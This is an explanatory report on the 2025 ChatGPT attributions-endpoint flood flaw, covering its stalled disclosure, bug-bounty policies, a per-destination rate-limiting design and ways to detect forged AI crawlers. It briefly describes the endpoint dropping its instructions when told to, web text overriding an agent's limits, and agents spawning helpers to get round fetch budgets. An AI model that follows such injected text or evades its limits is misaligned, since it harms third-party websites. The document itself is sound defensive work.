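Many companies that invite reports offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test within the company's rules. Under its bounty rules as of July 2024, OpenAI made this promise to researchers who tested only the listed systems, used their own accounts and avoided disrupting anything. Researchers also had to communicate through Bugcrowd, which runs the programme, and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

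A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. OpenAI's does not stop Microsoft, the tester's hosting company or the owner of a flooded website from taking action against the tester, and it does not bind public prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions in other countries, including Germany, where Flesch works.

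On a strict reading of OpenAI's rules, Flesch lost their protection when he published without permission, and perhaps earlier, when he wrote to people outside Bugcrowd. But the same rules committed OpenAI to a prompt first response, which he says he never received. There is no report that OpenAI took or threatened legal action against him.

CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's usage policy more broadly prohibited people from getting around its safeguards without the company's support, and that OpenAI relied partly on a network of outside testers it directed. Some security experts worried that such arrangements would narrow what researchers study and discourage them from speaking openly.

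### The reports of January 2025

Flesch did not publish the dates of his messages. He found the flaw in January and published on Friday 10 January, so he had at most nine days to report it privately. The table draws on his advisory, as reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and his comments on Hacker News.

| Where Flesch sent the report | Response, according to Flesch |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty programme on Bugcrowd | Bugcrowd staff asked for videos and screenshots and would not forward the report. OpenAI did not respond. |
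| OpenAI's security mailbox | A message said the mailbox was no longer in use and directed him to Bugcrowd. |
| OpenAI's code pages on GitHub | Nobody answered. |
| OpenAI's privacy addresses | A reply, which he believed AI had written, pointed to a page of common questions. |
| OpenAI's customer support | He received the same kind of reply. |
| Microsoft's security and abuse mailboxes | Nobody answered. |
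| Microsoft's online forms | He received one email for each network address he had reported, and half an hour later another for each, closing the case. |
| The contacts listed for Azure's network | Nobody answered. |
| Cloudflare's bounty programme on HackerOne | HackerOne staff closed the report as "informative" and refused to pass it to Cloudflare. |

Cloudflare is on the list because it operated the gateway in front of ChatGPT's website. Flesch hoped it would warn such a well-known customer. HackerOne is a competitor of Bugcrowd.

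The reply Flesch got from the security mailbox, that nobody used it, is puzzling because OpenAI's contact file for security researchers still listed the address for direct email three months later, in April 2025. The CVE policy that OpenAI published that November also gives the address for questions. OpenAI may have closed the mailbox temporarily, or the reply may only have meant that new reports should go through Bugcrowd.

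Accounts differ on what prompted OpenAI to disable the endpoint. On Hacker News, Flesch credited the attention his post got there and called the outcome "sheer luck". CyberScoop, also citing Flesch, reported that the companies ignored or dismissed him until news outlets began covering the flaw. The Hacker News explanation is slightly better supported, because he reported that the endpoint was off in the same discussion where he had raised the problem and didn't mention any news coverage. But reporters may already have been asking OpenAI questions by then, and both kinds of publicity could have contributed.

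OpenAI, Microsoft and Bugcrowd have made no known public statement about how they handled the reports. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Microsoft for comment, but its article contains no reply, and SiliconANGLE's article has no statement from either company. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's engineers read the report and gave it a low priority or never saw it.

### A report that OpenAI did answer

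Another report from the same winter went better at first. ChatGPT checks the web addresses in a conversation before it displays images or opens links. The security company Tenable found that this check always approved addresses at bing.com, including ones that forward visitors to other websites. An attacker could use such links to get around the check and load malicious content.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* includes a dated record of its exchange with OpenAI. On 10 December 2024, Tenable emailed to ask for a security contact, OpenAI requested the report, Tenable sent it, and OpenAI confirmed receipt. Tenable asked for an update a week later. On 3 January, OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable asked for updates five more times between 12 January and 4 March, and the record shows no reply. OpenAI had still not fixed the flaw when Tenable published,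 at least 84 days after reporting it.

The comparison is limited because Tenable is an established company and the record comes from Tenable itself. But it shows that a person at OpenAI could answer a security email within a day, which makes the complete silence Flesch describes harder to explain. The New Year holiday cannot fully explain the silence either, because OpenAI added someone to Tenable's conversation during the period when Flesch was probably sending his reports.

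OpenAI disabled the attributions endpoint within 11 days of publication, but Tenable's private report led to no fix in 12 weeks, even though it reached a person. Publicity may explain the difference, but so may the difficulty of the fixes. An engineer can switch off an endpoint quickly, whereas a stricter check on links might have broken many legitimate links from Bing.

### Why did nobody act?

Flesch and other Hacker News users mostly blamed incentives, since the flaw threatened other people's websites and OpenAI risked little except its reputation. One user compared OpenAI to internet providers that had long neglected a type of flood because it did not hurt their own services. The explanation is plausible, since Facebook refused to fix a similar flaw in 2014. But OpenAI did have some reasons to act, because it was paying for the traffic and hosting companies might have blocked its fetcher.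 The flaw Tenable found also put OpenAI's own users at risk, and OpenAI was slow to fix that too.

Incentives matter only once somebody has understood the report. Flesch says Bugcrowd's staff asked for recordings instead of running his short demonstration, which suggests that the report stalled before anyone at OpenAI weighed the harm. He blamed incompetence, but the staff may have had a better reason to hesitate, because running the program would have made a customer's live service send a burst of traffic to a machine they did not control. Asking for a recording first was safer, but that concern would not explain why they refused to forward the report.

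Many bounty programmes exclude denial of service because they don't want people to test it on live systems. OpenAI's July 2024 rules didn't explicitly exclude it, but they forbade disrupting systems and offered no reward for findings that Bugcrowd's rating scheme classed as informational. HackerOne staff used a similar label when they closed the report to Cloudflare. A Hacker News user recalled that Cloudflare had earlier declined to treat another flaw as a security problem, even though it let a compressed request of about 1 kilobyte expand to a gigabyte before reaching a customer's server. Reluctance to accept denial-of-service reports therefore fits Cloudflare's programme better than OpenAI's, where nobody is known to have called the report out of scope.

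Another possibility is that reviewers had too many weak reports to read. Most of the evidence for this dates from 2026. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's system for sorting reports, describes a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. There is nothing to fix in 24% of them, down from a peak of 42%, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. At those rates, checking the reports with nothing to fix takes at least 2,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 15 engineers.

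Ellis argues that obvious junk takes little effort to close and that plausible but mistaken reports cause most of the work. He says that when Bugcrowd designed its queue, almost nothing mattered more than not rejecting a real flaw. Flesch's report seems to be a case where a real flaw was rejected. Ellis accepts part of the blame for the industry's problems, because companies like his competed on how many reports they could deliver.

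The surge Ellis describes mostly came after January 2025, so it can't explain Flesch's experience on its own. Weak reports were already a nuisance by then, and Flesch said he had received many himself. But he had reported the flaw under his own name, with a program ready to run, so a reviewer could have told his report from junk fairly quickly.

Divided responsibility best explains Microsoft's and Cloudflare's behaviour. OpenAI wrote the endpoint, Microsoft owned the machines that sent the traffic, and Cloudflare passed on the incoming requests. Microsoft's forms treated each network address as a separate case, which suits a single misbehaving machine but not a flaw in a customer's software. Microsoft's staff may also have seen little traffic from the addresses and concluded that nothing was wrong. None of this excuses OpenAI, which owned the faulty endpoint and could switch it off without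 the other companies' help.

OpenAI most likely left the report unanswered because its process for receiving reports failed. Bugcrowd did not pass the report on, the security mailbox sent Flesch back to Bugcrowd, and his other messages to OpenAI got either no reply or a link to common questions. Weak incentives probably made the company less likely to notice. This conclusion relies on Flesch's account of his exchanges with Bugcrowd and OpenAI, and the companies' records could show that it is wrong.

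### Was a week's notice enough?

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. SRLabs' *Vulnerability disclosure best practices* divides the process into discovery, reporting, checking, planning a fix, installing it and informing the public. A week is short for this at a large company, as one Hacker News user told Flesch. OpenAI's rules mentioned 90 days, Tenable waited 12 weeks, and the tester who published Google's link-preview flaw in 2011 waited 19 days.

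Publishing also created a risk, because the endpoint still worked on 10 January and the advisory explained how to misuse it. A competent programmer could have corrected the deliberate errors in the demonstration. Website owners gained little from the warning, because they could not fix OpenAI's endpoint.

In Flesch's favour, a 90-day deadline gives a company time to work on a report it has received, and he had no sign that any engineer had received his. Waiting longer would have helped only if someone had read one of the messages. Meanwhile, any attacker who opened the same developer tools could have found the flaw. A flaw in a hosted service also takes less time to fix than one in installed software, because the provider can change its own servers in minutes and customers have nothing to update.

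Some people in the industry now think 90 days is generally too long. The introduction to CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*, a podcast episode with Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security, describes the deadline as a product of an era when humans found and reported bugs. AI tools can find flaws quickly, so an attacker is more likely to discover the same flaw while the original finder waits. That argument was weaker in January 2025, but someone else was always likely to find a flaw that took ten minutes to find by hand.

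A week was enough to show that the ordinary channels were not working, but it probably did not justify publishing a demonstration, because Flesch had other options. He could have announced that an unfixed flaw existed without describing it, or set a public deadline. He could also have asked a neutral coordinator, such as Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, to contact OpenAI. He mentions no such attempt in his advisory, although his list of channels may be incomplete. Any of these steps might have drawn the same attention with less risk to websites, but OpenAI might also have ignored them.

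### Reporting a similar flaw in 2026

OpenAI has since made more specific promises. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks finders to keep the details private while it works on a fix. It promises to agree a publication date once the fix is in place, but it sets no deadline for the fix. A finder who receives an acknowledgement and then hears nothing, as Tenable did, would therefore have no agreed publication date. In its brief general disclosure policy, OpenAI sends finders to the bounty programme, where Flesch's report stalled.

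OpenAI's CVE policy covers flaws that could compromise its systems, the software it distributes, or data. The attributions flaw threatened other people's websites and left these largely intact. OpenAI also says it generally will not reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers. Either reason would probably keep the flaw from receiving an identifier today.

Leaving hosted services out of the CVE catalogue is defensible, because an entry mainly tells people which software to update, and ChatGPT's users could not have updated the endpoint. But without entries, researchers can't easily count such flaws or check whether a provider repeats its mistakes. The omission also distorts comparisons between hosted and installed agents. The flaws found by AgentDoS have received 15 CVE identifiers and those found by AgentFuzz 23, because other people install the affected agents, but an identical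 flaw in a hosted agent might not be recorded publicly.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes, so choosing the wrong one should matter less than before. The new programme covers cases in which an agent performs a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's website. It has no equivalent category for other people's websites, but another category covers any potentially harmful action by an agent if the report shows plausible and material harm. A flood caused by an agent might qualify, but one caused by ordinary code, as in the most likely explanation of the attributions flaw, fits less well. OpenAI may also consider other flaws that lead directly to "user harm", but the owner of a flooded website may not use OpenAI's products.

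The programme still runs on Bugcrowd, according to SecurityWeek, and follows most of the security programme's rules. Tests of tools connected through MCP must also comply with the terms of any third party involved. This rule protects outside companies during testing, but it does not make harm to them grounds for a reward.

Another OpenAI policy, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), describes how OpenAI tells other companies and volunteer developers about flaws it finds in their software. It does not cover cases in which OpenAI's own software harms an outsider.

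People who find flaws now face more obstacles when they start to report them. Bugcrowd said its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* dates that growth to March. Bugcrowd blamed beginners who submit unchecked AI output, automated bulk submissions, and security firms that send weak reports to train their own AI systems on the verdicts. Anyone who submits ten invalid reports must now prove their identity, and ten in a row can lead to a 30-day suspension. These rules would not have affected Flesch unless he had a record of invalid reports, and they might have given reviewers more time to read his report.

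Other organisations have gone further. Computing reports that Nextcloud paused its bounty programme in April and that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suspended its paid programme in January. Google froze its programme for open-source software, which *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links to a flood of poorly researched AI reports. Ellis sees such restrictions as a way to gain time. He thinks a real flaw is a risk that somebody needs to hear about, even when reviewers are busy.

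The number of reports may stay high even if their quality recovers. According to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl now receives about twice as many reports as in 2025, and almost all of them involve AI. Yet 15–16% describe confirmed vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the surge, and more of the rest identify ordinary bugs. Junk reports are no longer curl's main problem, but its developers have more real work to do.

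Some proposals would involve governments. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article that calls for a national and international effort to coordinate disclosure among software companies, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. A body that coordinated disclosure could help finders when a company and its bounty platform don't respond, and represent website owners who have no contract with the provider. But the article concentrates on distributing patches faster, and people who find flaws in a hosted service need a body that can get the provider's attention.

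## How can a provider prevent its service from being used this way?

A provider can prevent most flooding by limiting the total rate at which its servers contact any one website. Checks on the incoming request, such as a cap on the number of links, take little work and are worth having, but an attacker can get around them by sending more requests. The design below is described in the order that a request passes through a fetching service. Its numbers are examples that a provider would have to adjust to its own traffic.

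### Checking the incoming request

The provider should first decide whether outsiders need to submit web addresses. For the attributions endpoint, the app could have sent only an answer's ID and let OpenAI's servers look up the links. Alternatively, the servers could have signed each list of citations with a code that only they can compute, and refused any list without a valid code. Neither method works for a page-reading tool, because its users choose the pages.

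An endpoint that has to accept addresses should require a login or a session token, a temporary code that the service gives the app at the start of a visit. A token lets the service count requests even from people without an account. Requiring either one helps the provider trace and block attackers, but it doesn't stop a flood.

Next, the service should cap the list, for example at 20 links. It should reject a longer list instead of cutting it short, since its own app would never send one. Google's page-reading tool already has a cap of 20, and Adobe's *Input limiting* describes shop software with the same default, which developers can change. OWASP's API guidance, as Technical Sharing reproduces it, recommends a maximum number of items in a list and a maximum length for each piece of text. Under the design rule in API Evangelist's *OWASP API4 2023 Array Limit*, developers declare the maximum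 number of items in the API's formal description and restrict the individual items too. An automated check can then find any list without a limit before the endpoint goes live.

### Recognising links to the same site

The service then normalises each address, rewriting it in a standard form so that different spellings of the same address match. It puts the site's name in lower case, removes any port number that browsers assume by default, and drops anything after a # sign, which browsers never send to the server.

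Normalising should stop there. Ignoring the endings of addresses could catch more repeats, but those endings often select different content, as Facebook found with pictures. Treating different addresses as one page can also expose private information. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which shared caches did this and gave one user's private page to another. Their own tests of AI services with personalised links found no such leak.

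OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), on server-side request forgery, recommends a list of permitted protocols, ports and destinations. A service that reads the public web can't list its destinations in advance, but it can restrict itself to web protocols and the two standard web ports. This would almost certainly have stopped all 50 links in Flesch's published program, because they used random port numbers. An attacker could get around the port restriction by leaving the port numbers out.

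The service now looks up the network address behind each site's name and refuses private addresses. It must then connect to the address it checked, without looking up the name again. Otherwise, whoever controls the name can change where it points between the two lookups, and the service will connect to an address it hasn't checked. This attack is called DNS rebinding.

The service can group links by registered domain or by network address. Under the first method, news.example.com and shop.example.com both count as example.com. The service removes repeated links and accepts at most five pages from one registered domain in each request, which is enough for most answers that cite the same newspaper several times.

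Removing repeats within one list doesn't stop separate requests from fetching the same page. Before fetching a page, the service therefore looks for a stored copy. If there is none, it checks whether another of its servers is already fetching the page and, if so, waits for that result. This second check matters in a sudden burst of requests, when no copy has been stored yet.

### One limit for each destination

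Each site has an allowance of ten fetches, which refills at one per second, and at most two connections to it may be open at once. Each network address may serve many sites, so it has a larger allowance of 50 fetches, which refills at ten per second. All the provider's servers and features share the same records. If citations, search and agents each had their own limit of one fetch per second, a site could receive three per second.

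```
may_fetch(site, ip):
    do as one step, so that no other server can interrupt:
        for record in (shared[site], shared[ip]):
            refill = (now - record.updated) * record.rate
            record.allowance = min(record.burst,
                                   record.allowance + refill)
            record.updated = now

        for record in (shared[site], shared[ip]):
            if now < record.paused_until:       return no
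            if record.allowance < 1:            return no
            if record.open >= record.max_open:  return no

        for record in (shared[site], shared[ip]):
            record.allowance -= 1
            record.open += 1
        return yes

after_fetch(site, ip, result):
    shared[site].open -= 1
    shared[ip].open -= 1
    if result is an overload error or there was no answer:
        shared[site].failures += 1
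        if result names a waiting time:
            shared[site].paused_until = now + that time
        else if shared[site].failures >= 3:
            shared[site].paused_until = now + 60 seconds
    else:
        shared[site].failures = 0
```

For a site, *burst* is 10, *rate* is 1 and *max_open* is 2. If a request isn't allowed, the service can try again after a few seconds. If it still isn't allowed, the service tells the user that it couldn't read the page just now.

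OWASP's advice on language models recommends quotas that "restrict the number of requests a single source entity can make". These quotas protect the provider's computers and budget, but they don't protect a website from an attacker who uses many accounts: if each account can trigger one fetch a second, 1,000 accounts can send one site 1,000 requests a second. To keep the total at one request a second, the provider would have to limit each of those accounts to one fetch about every 17 minutes, and honest users would leave. A limit of one fetch a second to each website would keep the total at that rate however many accounts take part.

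A provider still needs to limit requests per client as well as per site. Otherwise, one client could make the service fetch a page a second from each of 10,000 sites. That wouldn't overload any of the sites, but the provider would pay for all the requests.

### Redirects, large pages and errors

If a site replies with a redirect, the service should treat the new address as a new request and repeat every check, including the limit. It should give up after about five redirects. Developers have to set this up themselves, because common web libraries follow redirects automatically. The *Security* documentation for one such library, curl_cffi, warns that following redirects automatically is fine in a desktop program but dangerous on a server that fetches addresses supplied by users. OWASP recommends switching redirects off. That suits a service that contacts a few known partners, but a service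 that reads web pages would fail to open many ordinary links, since websites routinely redirect visitors to an encrypted version or a new address.

The service should also stop downloading a page once it has the data it needs. The median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes, so a 1-megabyte cap would cover most pages, and a feature that reads only titles could stop much sooner. The cap should also apply to the decompressed data, because a small compressed file could otherwise exhaust the fetcher's memory.

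The pseudocode's pause after server errors follows advice for crawlers. *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, recommends that crawlers back off when a server reports errors. Preferably, they should also watch for changes in how quickly the server responds. Response time gives earlier warning than errors, because a site usually slows down before it fails.

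Finally, the service stores the result for later requests. It might keep a successful copy for 30 minutes and then check with the site whether the page has changed, as browsers do. It should also store failures, but only for about a minute at first, so that users soon get a repaired page, and for longer if the page keeps failing.

A publisher may forbid the provider from storing a page. If the provider obeys, it must fetch the page again for every question about it, and an attacker might deliberately choose such pages. The per-destination limit still applies to these fetches, so the provider can follow the instruction without exposing the site to a flood.

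### The list of 5,000 links again

Suppose an attacker submits the 5,000 links from the earlier example, all leading to one website. A fifth are disguised repeats, spread evenly through the list, and the other 4,000 lead to different pages. The attack ends at once if only the service itself can write lists, so the table covers the case where the endpoint has to accept links from users and all the links arrive within one minute.

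| Step | Fetches that could still reach the site |
|---|---|
| No limits | 5,000 |
| Login required | 5,000, because the attacker has an account |
| At most 20 links per request | 0, until the attacker splits the list into 250 requests, then 5,000 again |
| At most 10 requests a minute per account | 5,000, if the attacker uses 25 accounts |
| Addresses normalised and repeats removed | 4,000 |
| At most five pages per site in each request | 1,250 |
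| Limit per destination | 70 (an allowance of 10, plus 60 refilled during the minute) |
| At most two connections at once | 70, but never more than two together |
| Redirects checked again | 70, including any fetches redirected from other sites |
| Pause after errors | 70, or about 13 if the site starts to fail after the first ten |

Stored copies don't reduce the total, because each remaining link leads to a different page. The size cap doesn't reduce it either, but it keeps the traffic below 70 megabytes even if every link leads to a huge file.

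The example site could build 6,000 pages in that minute, so 70 would use about 1% of its capacity. The slow database site could answer only 120 searches, so 70 would use more than half. Visitors might notice, which is a reason to reduce the rate when a site's responses slow down.

The attacker sent 250 requests to cause 70 fetches. A more careful attacker could cause the same 70 fetches with 14 requests containing five links each, a request amplification of 5. Some amplification remains, but the attacker can't raise the total number of fetches by adding accounts or links.

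### Problems with a limit per site

Many websites can share one network address. A hosting company may put hundreds of small sites on one machine, and a content delivery network may serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same address. If the service allowed only one fetch a second per address, a few popular sites would use up the allowance for all the others. The limit per address therefore has to be looser than the limit per site, and looser still for the published addresses of large delivery networks. This leaves small sites on a shared machine less protected, so the pause after errors has to compensate. The service should pause fetches to the whole address after a failed connection, but only to the affected site after an error from that site.

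One site can have many names, such as a1.example.com and a2.example.com, which its owner can create without limit, so the service should group requests by registered domain. Some platforms give each customer a name under the platform's own domain, and the service should treat those customers as separate sites. It can identify these platforms from a public list that browsers use. An attacker could also register a hundred new domains and point them all at the victim's machine. The limit per address would still hold the total to ten requests a second after the initial burst. Encrypted requests would fail before any page was sent, because the victim's server has no certificate for the attacker's names. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, one machine can use a vast number of addresses, so the service should apply the limit to blocks of addresses.

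Two domain names that lead to the same origin server are harder to detect when they go through a content delivery network, because the fetcher has only the network's addresses. The fetcher can still detect slow responses and errors, and the delivery network can apply its own limits.

The provider must count fetches to each site across all its data centres, because twenty data centres that each allow one fetch a second would together allow 20. It can keep all the records in one central store. Each check may then take a tenth of a second to travel there and back, which is tolerable because fetching the page often takes longer. Alternatively, the provider can use the site's name to calculate which data centre handles every fetch for that site. The records for a site and its network address may then be in different places, so the service has to reserve a fetch under the site's limit and release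 it if the address has reached its own limit. If the records become unreachable, each data centre should apply a twentieth of the normal limit rather than remove the limit.

Many people may have legitimate reasons to ask about a popular site at the same time. If they all ask about the same article, the provider can answer them from one shared copy. According to the documentation that Chen and colleagues cite, Google's tool reads a page from Google's search index if it can, and contacts the website only if the page is missing there. Shared copies don't help when people ask about thousands of different pages on a large site, such as an encyclopedia. For such sites, the limit on requests should rise slowly, over days, as long as the site keeps responding quickly, and drop within seconds when it doesn't. Site owners could also ask for a higher limit after proving that they control the site.

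Somebody could abuse the per-site limit by using up a site's allowance to keep it out of AI answers. If the limit is one fetch a second and each request can include five links, this takes 12 requests a minute, which is far less effort than a flood. A shop might do this to a competitor, or a politician's supporters might do it to a newspaper before an election.

The service can make this harder by taking turns among waiting clients instead of serving requests in order of arrival. An honest reader competing with 25 hostile accounts would then wait at most 26 seconds. With 1,000 hostile accounts the wait would be almost 17 minutes, so the service should also reserve part of the allowance for established accounts and offer an older copy of the page, labeled with its date. It should never record its own refusal of a request as a failure of the page, or a short attack could keep the page out of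 answers for hours. These measures don't remove the problem, but it does less damage than a flood would because people can still visit the site directly.

### Limits for agents

A developer might instruct an agent to open no more than ten pages on any website. The model may stop following this instruction during a long task, or text on a web page may override it. The attributions endpoint disregarded its earlier instructions when Flesch told it to. The limit therefore belongs in the code that sends the requests, which can block an eleventh page regardless of the model's output.

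The checks in a provider's fetcher work only if the agent has no other way to reach the web. Many agents can write and run programs, which could open their own connections and send requests far faster than the model could by calling a tool. OWASP recommends putting the function that fetches remote content on a separate network and blocking all but essential traffic by default. For agents, this means letting the machine that runs their programs connect only to the provider's fetcher. A browser that an agent controls should also connect only through the fetcher, because one page can trigger dozens of further requests for images and scripts. Pellegrino and colleagues recommended in 2016 that services limit how fast the programs in fetched pages can send requests.

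An agent also needs a budget for the whole task, such as 200 fetches in total and 30 from any one site. Any agents it starts should draw on the same budget. Otherwise, it could start 20 helpers with 200 fetches each and reach 4,000. For larger jobs, such as checking every page of a company's own site for broken links, the service can ask the user to approve a higher number, but approval should never override the limit per destination, because the user has no authority over somebody else's server.

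When the fetcher refuses a request, it should return an error message that clearly states the refusal and how long the model must wait. A vague error may lead the model to try again with a slightly different address. The fetcher would refuse those attempts too, but the provider would pay for the model's extra computation.

Chen and colleagues suggest labeling each request as essential to the agent's answer or only exploratory. An overloaded website could then serve the essential requests first. This could help with legitimate traffic, but an attacker's requests might also carry the "essential" label, so labeling can't replace a limit.

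Some tools run on other companies' servers. The provider can control how often its own agents call these tools but not how many web requests the servers make, so the tools' operators have to limit those requests.

### Monitoring and emergency controls

Providers usually monitor the requests they receive. To detect this kind of abuse, they also have to count the requests they send to each destination. Illyes and colleagues advise crawler operators to log the addresses they have visited, the number of requests to each, and any errors. A provider could set one alert for when a site receives many times its usual number of requests from the provider, and another for when a single incoming request causes more than, say, 20 fetches. The second alert should check each request individually, because one request with 5,000 links would barely change the average across a million ordinary ones.

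The provider should log which client caused each fetch, because the victim sees only the provider's network addresses. These logs also show what people read, so the provider should delete the full URLs after a short time and keep only the totals for each site.

Staff need a way to stop the traffic quickly once an alarm goes off. A good off switch can block one destination, one client or one feature without shutting down the whole product. If the provider switches off title lookups, for example, the app can show the bare link and users will hardly notice. The person on duty at night must be allowed to use the switch, and the provider should test it regularly.

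Website owners need to know whose traffic they are receiving. The label on a request is weak evidence, because anybody can send requests labelled "ChatGPT-User". Illyes and colleagues therefore want crawler operators to publish their network addresses in a standard machine-readable format. Chen and colleagues also describe IETF proposals for cryptographic signatures, which would let a site verify a fetcher whatever address it connects from. If a site can't identify a fetcher, it may have to block all traffic from a cloud company, which would hurt the provider and many others. This gives a provider a reason to make its fetcher identifiable, even if it worries that sites will then find the fetcher easier to block.

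Illyes and colleagues also recommend that the page describing a crawler include a contact address. If strangers can direct a fetcher at a website, someone who can turn the fetcher off has to monitor that address at all hours. A programme for security researchers can't replace this contact, because the owner of a failing website may know nothing about the flaw that caused the traffic. OpenAI also aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, which is too slow for a site that is already down.

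### What current guidance leaves out

None of this guidance fully covers the problem. A provider could follow OWASP's advice on both server-side request forgery and language models and still send one public website thousands of requests.

The closest guidance comes from Illyes and colleagues, who write that crawlers must not interfere with a site's normal operation. Crawlers should limit their speed, avoid several simultaneous requests for the same page, and restrict how many links they follow in a row. Their draft defines a crawler as a program that works "without direct human initiation of individual requests", which excludes a tool that opens one page at a user's request but arguably includes an agent that finds links and chooses which to open on its own. The attributions endpoint falls between these cases because a person started the request but the service started each of the 5,000 fetches.

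The draft is also not a standard. The version that Illyes and colleagues posted earlier in April 2026 has expired, and the later one was due to expire on 23 October. Its security section contains only a placeholder, so the draft does not cover attackers who steer the crawler. Providers could still adopt its rules on speed and errors for their fetchers, since a website's server does the same work whether or not a person asked for the page.

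Providers' developer documentation mainly covers limits on individual requests. Google caps each request at 20 addresses, and Anthropic offers an optional cap on fetches per request, but neither cap limits how many pages all customers together can fetch from one website. Either company may have such a limit without publishing it.

### The fixes proposed in 2025

According to SiliconANGLE, Flesch recommended a strict limit on the number of links, a filter for duplicates, and rate limiting. All three belong in the design above, but an attacker can easily get around the first two. Rate limiting could have solved most of the problem if OpenAI had limited the requests to each website and not only those from each client. SiliconANGLE does not specify which kind he meant, but his advisory, as copied in the AI Incident Database, criticises OpenAI for not trying to limit connections to the same website.

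*How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025), by Qrator Labs, a company that sells DDoS protection, recommends a maximum of 10 or 20 links, a login or API key, monitoring, and delays between fetches from the same site. It also suggests that the service might treat all links to one domain as a single target. Fetching only one of them would be too strict, because an answer that cites four articles from one newspaper needs four titles. Slower fetching, which Qrator Labs offers as an alternative, keeps the feature working.

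Neither set of proposals covers redirects, sharing counts across data centres, or the risk that someone uses up a site's allowance. An engineer who added a limit per website would probably have soon run into the first two problems.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI disabled the endpoint. Qrator Labs calls this a stopgap that leaves the underlying problems in place. That is partly unfair, because the app did not need to send a list of links at all, so removing the endpoint was a better fix for that route than any cap or filter. The criticism does apply to the fetcher behind the endpoint, which may still lack a limit on requests to each website.

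## What can the operator of a targeted website do?

The operator of a flooded website sees a sudden burst of requests from an AI company's servers. Nothing in these requests identifies the attacker, as shown by the log lines from Flesch's advisory, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

The operator can reduce the load without knowing who is responsible. But the right response depends on whether the requests come from a crawler, a fetcher or an impostor, because the wrong block can remove the site from AI answers without stopping the flood.

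### Recognising the traffic

| Visitor | Label | Network address | Usual pattern in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | A crawler's name, such as GPTBot | On the company's list for that crawler | Many different pages over hours or days |
| Fetcher answering real questions | A fetcher's name, such as ChatGPT-User | On the list for that fetcher | Existing pages, usually a few at a time |
| Fetcher in a reflected flood | The same name | On the same list | A burst within seconds, often for variants of one page |
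| Impostor | Any name | Not on the list | Often sign-in pages or private files |

Heavy traffic from an AI company usually comes from its crawlers. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) describes a website he built for an invented company, with almost endless pages and no limits on bots. It served a billion requests in five months, peaking at about 1,500 a second. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, made 150.7 million of those requests, while ChatGPT's fetcher made 9,274. Few people would ask ChatGPT about a company that doesn't exist, so fetchers probably make up a larger share of traffic on other sites.

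Distinguishing a flood from honest use is harder, because volume alone proves little. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a case without malicious intent in which one fetcher sent a single site up to 39,000 requests a minute, or 650 a second. The requested addresses are better evidence. Several large AI services store a copy of a page and use it to answer many users, so even a popular article should cause few fetches once it is stored. Thousands of requests in one second for slightly different spellings of the same address suggest an attack or a software fault, and either justifies limiting the requests.

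### Checking for impostors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Amazon publish the network addresses their bots use. The operator can download the company's list for the bot named in the label and check whether the visitor's address is on it. OpenAI has separate lists for GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. If the site is behind a protective network, the operator must check the original visitor's address, which the network normally passes on in a header. The operator must also update the lists regularly, or the check will start to mistake genuine bots for impostors.

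This check is necessary because forging a label takes no skill. *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* (2026), by GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, describes traffic between 28 July and 23 August 2026 that used six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. All six names came from the same 824 addresses, none of which was on any of the companies' lists. The addresses belonged to 795 networks, so blocking one network would not have stopped the traffic. The forged ClaudeBot label matched Anthropic's real one exactly. Another name, Google-Extended, is only used in robots.txt and no Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were fake. A chart reprinted in Markovic's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026) shows the volumes of the six names within 0.2% of each other, which would be very unlikely if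 the traffic came from four companies' real crawlers.

Other security companies have seen the same trick. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for private files. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent in one week of October, all to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times as many visits as the security company Cequence counted from genuine agents across five industries that week.

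These impostors wanted passwords and secret files. The marketplace received less than one fake visit a second on average, far too few to overload it. The cases are good evidence that attackers forge AI companies' names, but none of them involved a flood.

GreyNoise also suggests treating a crawler as suspicious if it goes several days without requesting robots.txt. This test works for Anthropic's crawler, which requested that file more than any other, but it is unreliable for some others. Silvers counted only five requests for robots.txt from GPTBot and one from Meta's main crawler, although he doesn't mention checking the addresses they came from. Chen and colleagues saw none from ChatGPT-User.

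Address lists don't help with bots that present themselves as ordinary browsers. Chen and colleagues examined 100 random requests from xAI's fetcher, which labels itself as a browser, and found that only 38 came from hosting companies. Pogorelec describes a telecom company that noticed a disguised personal agent because about 98% of the agent's traffic switched to a new browser version within 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks. Few small sites have enough traffic or staff to find such a pattern.

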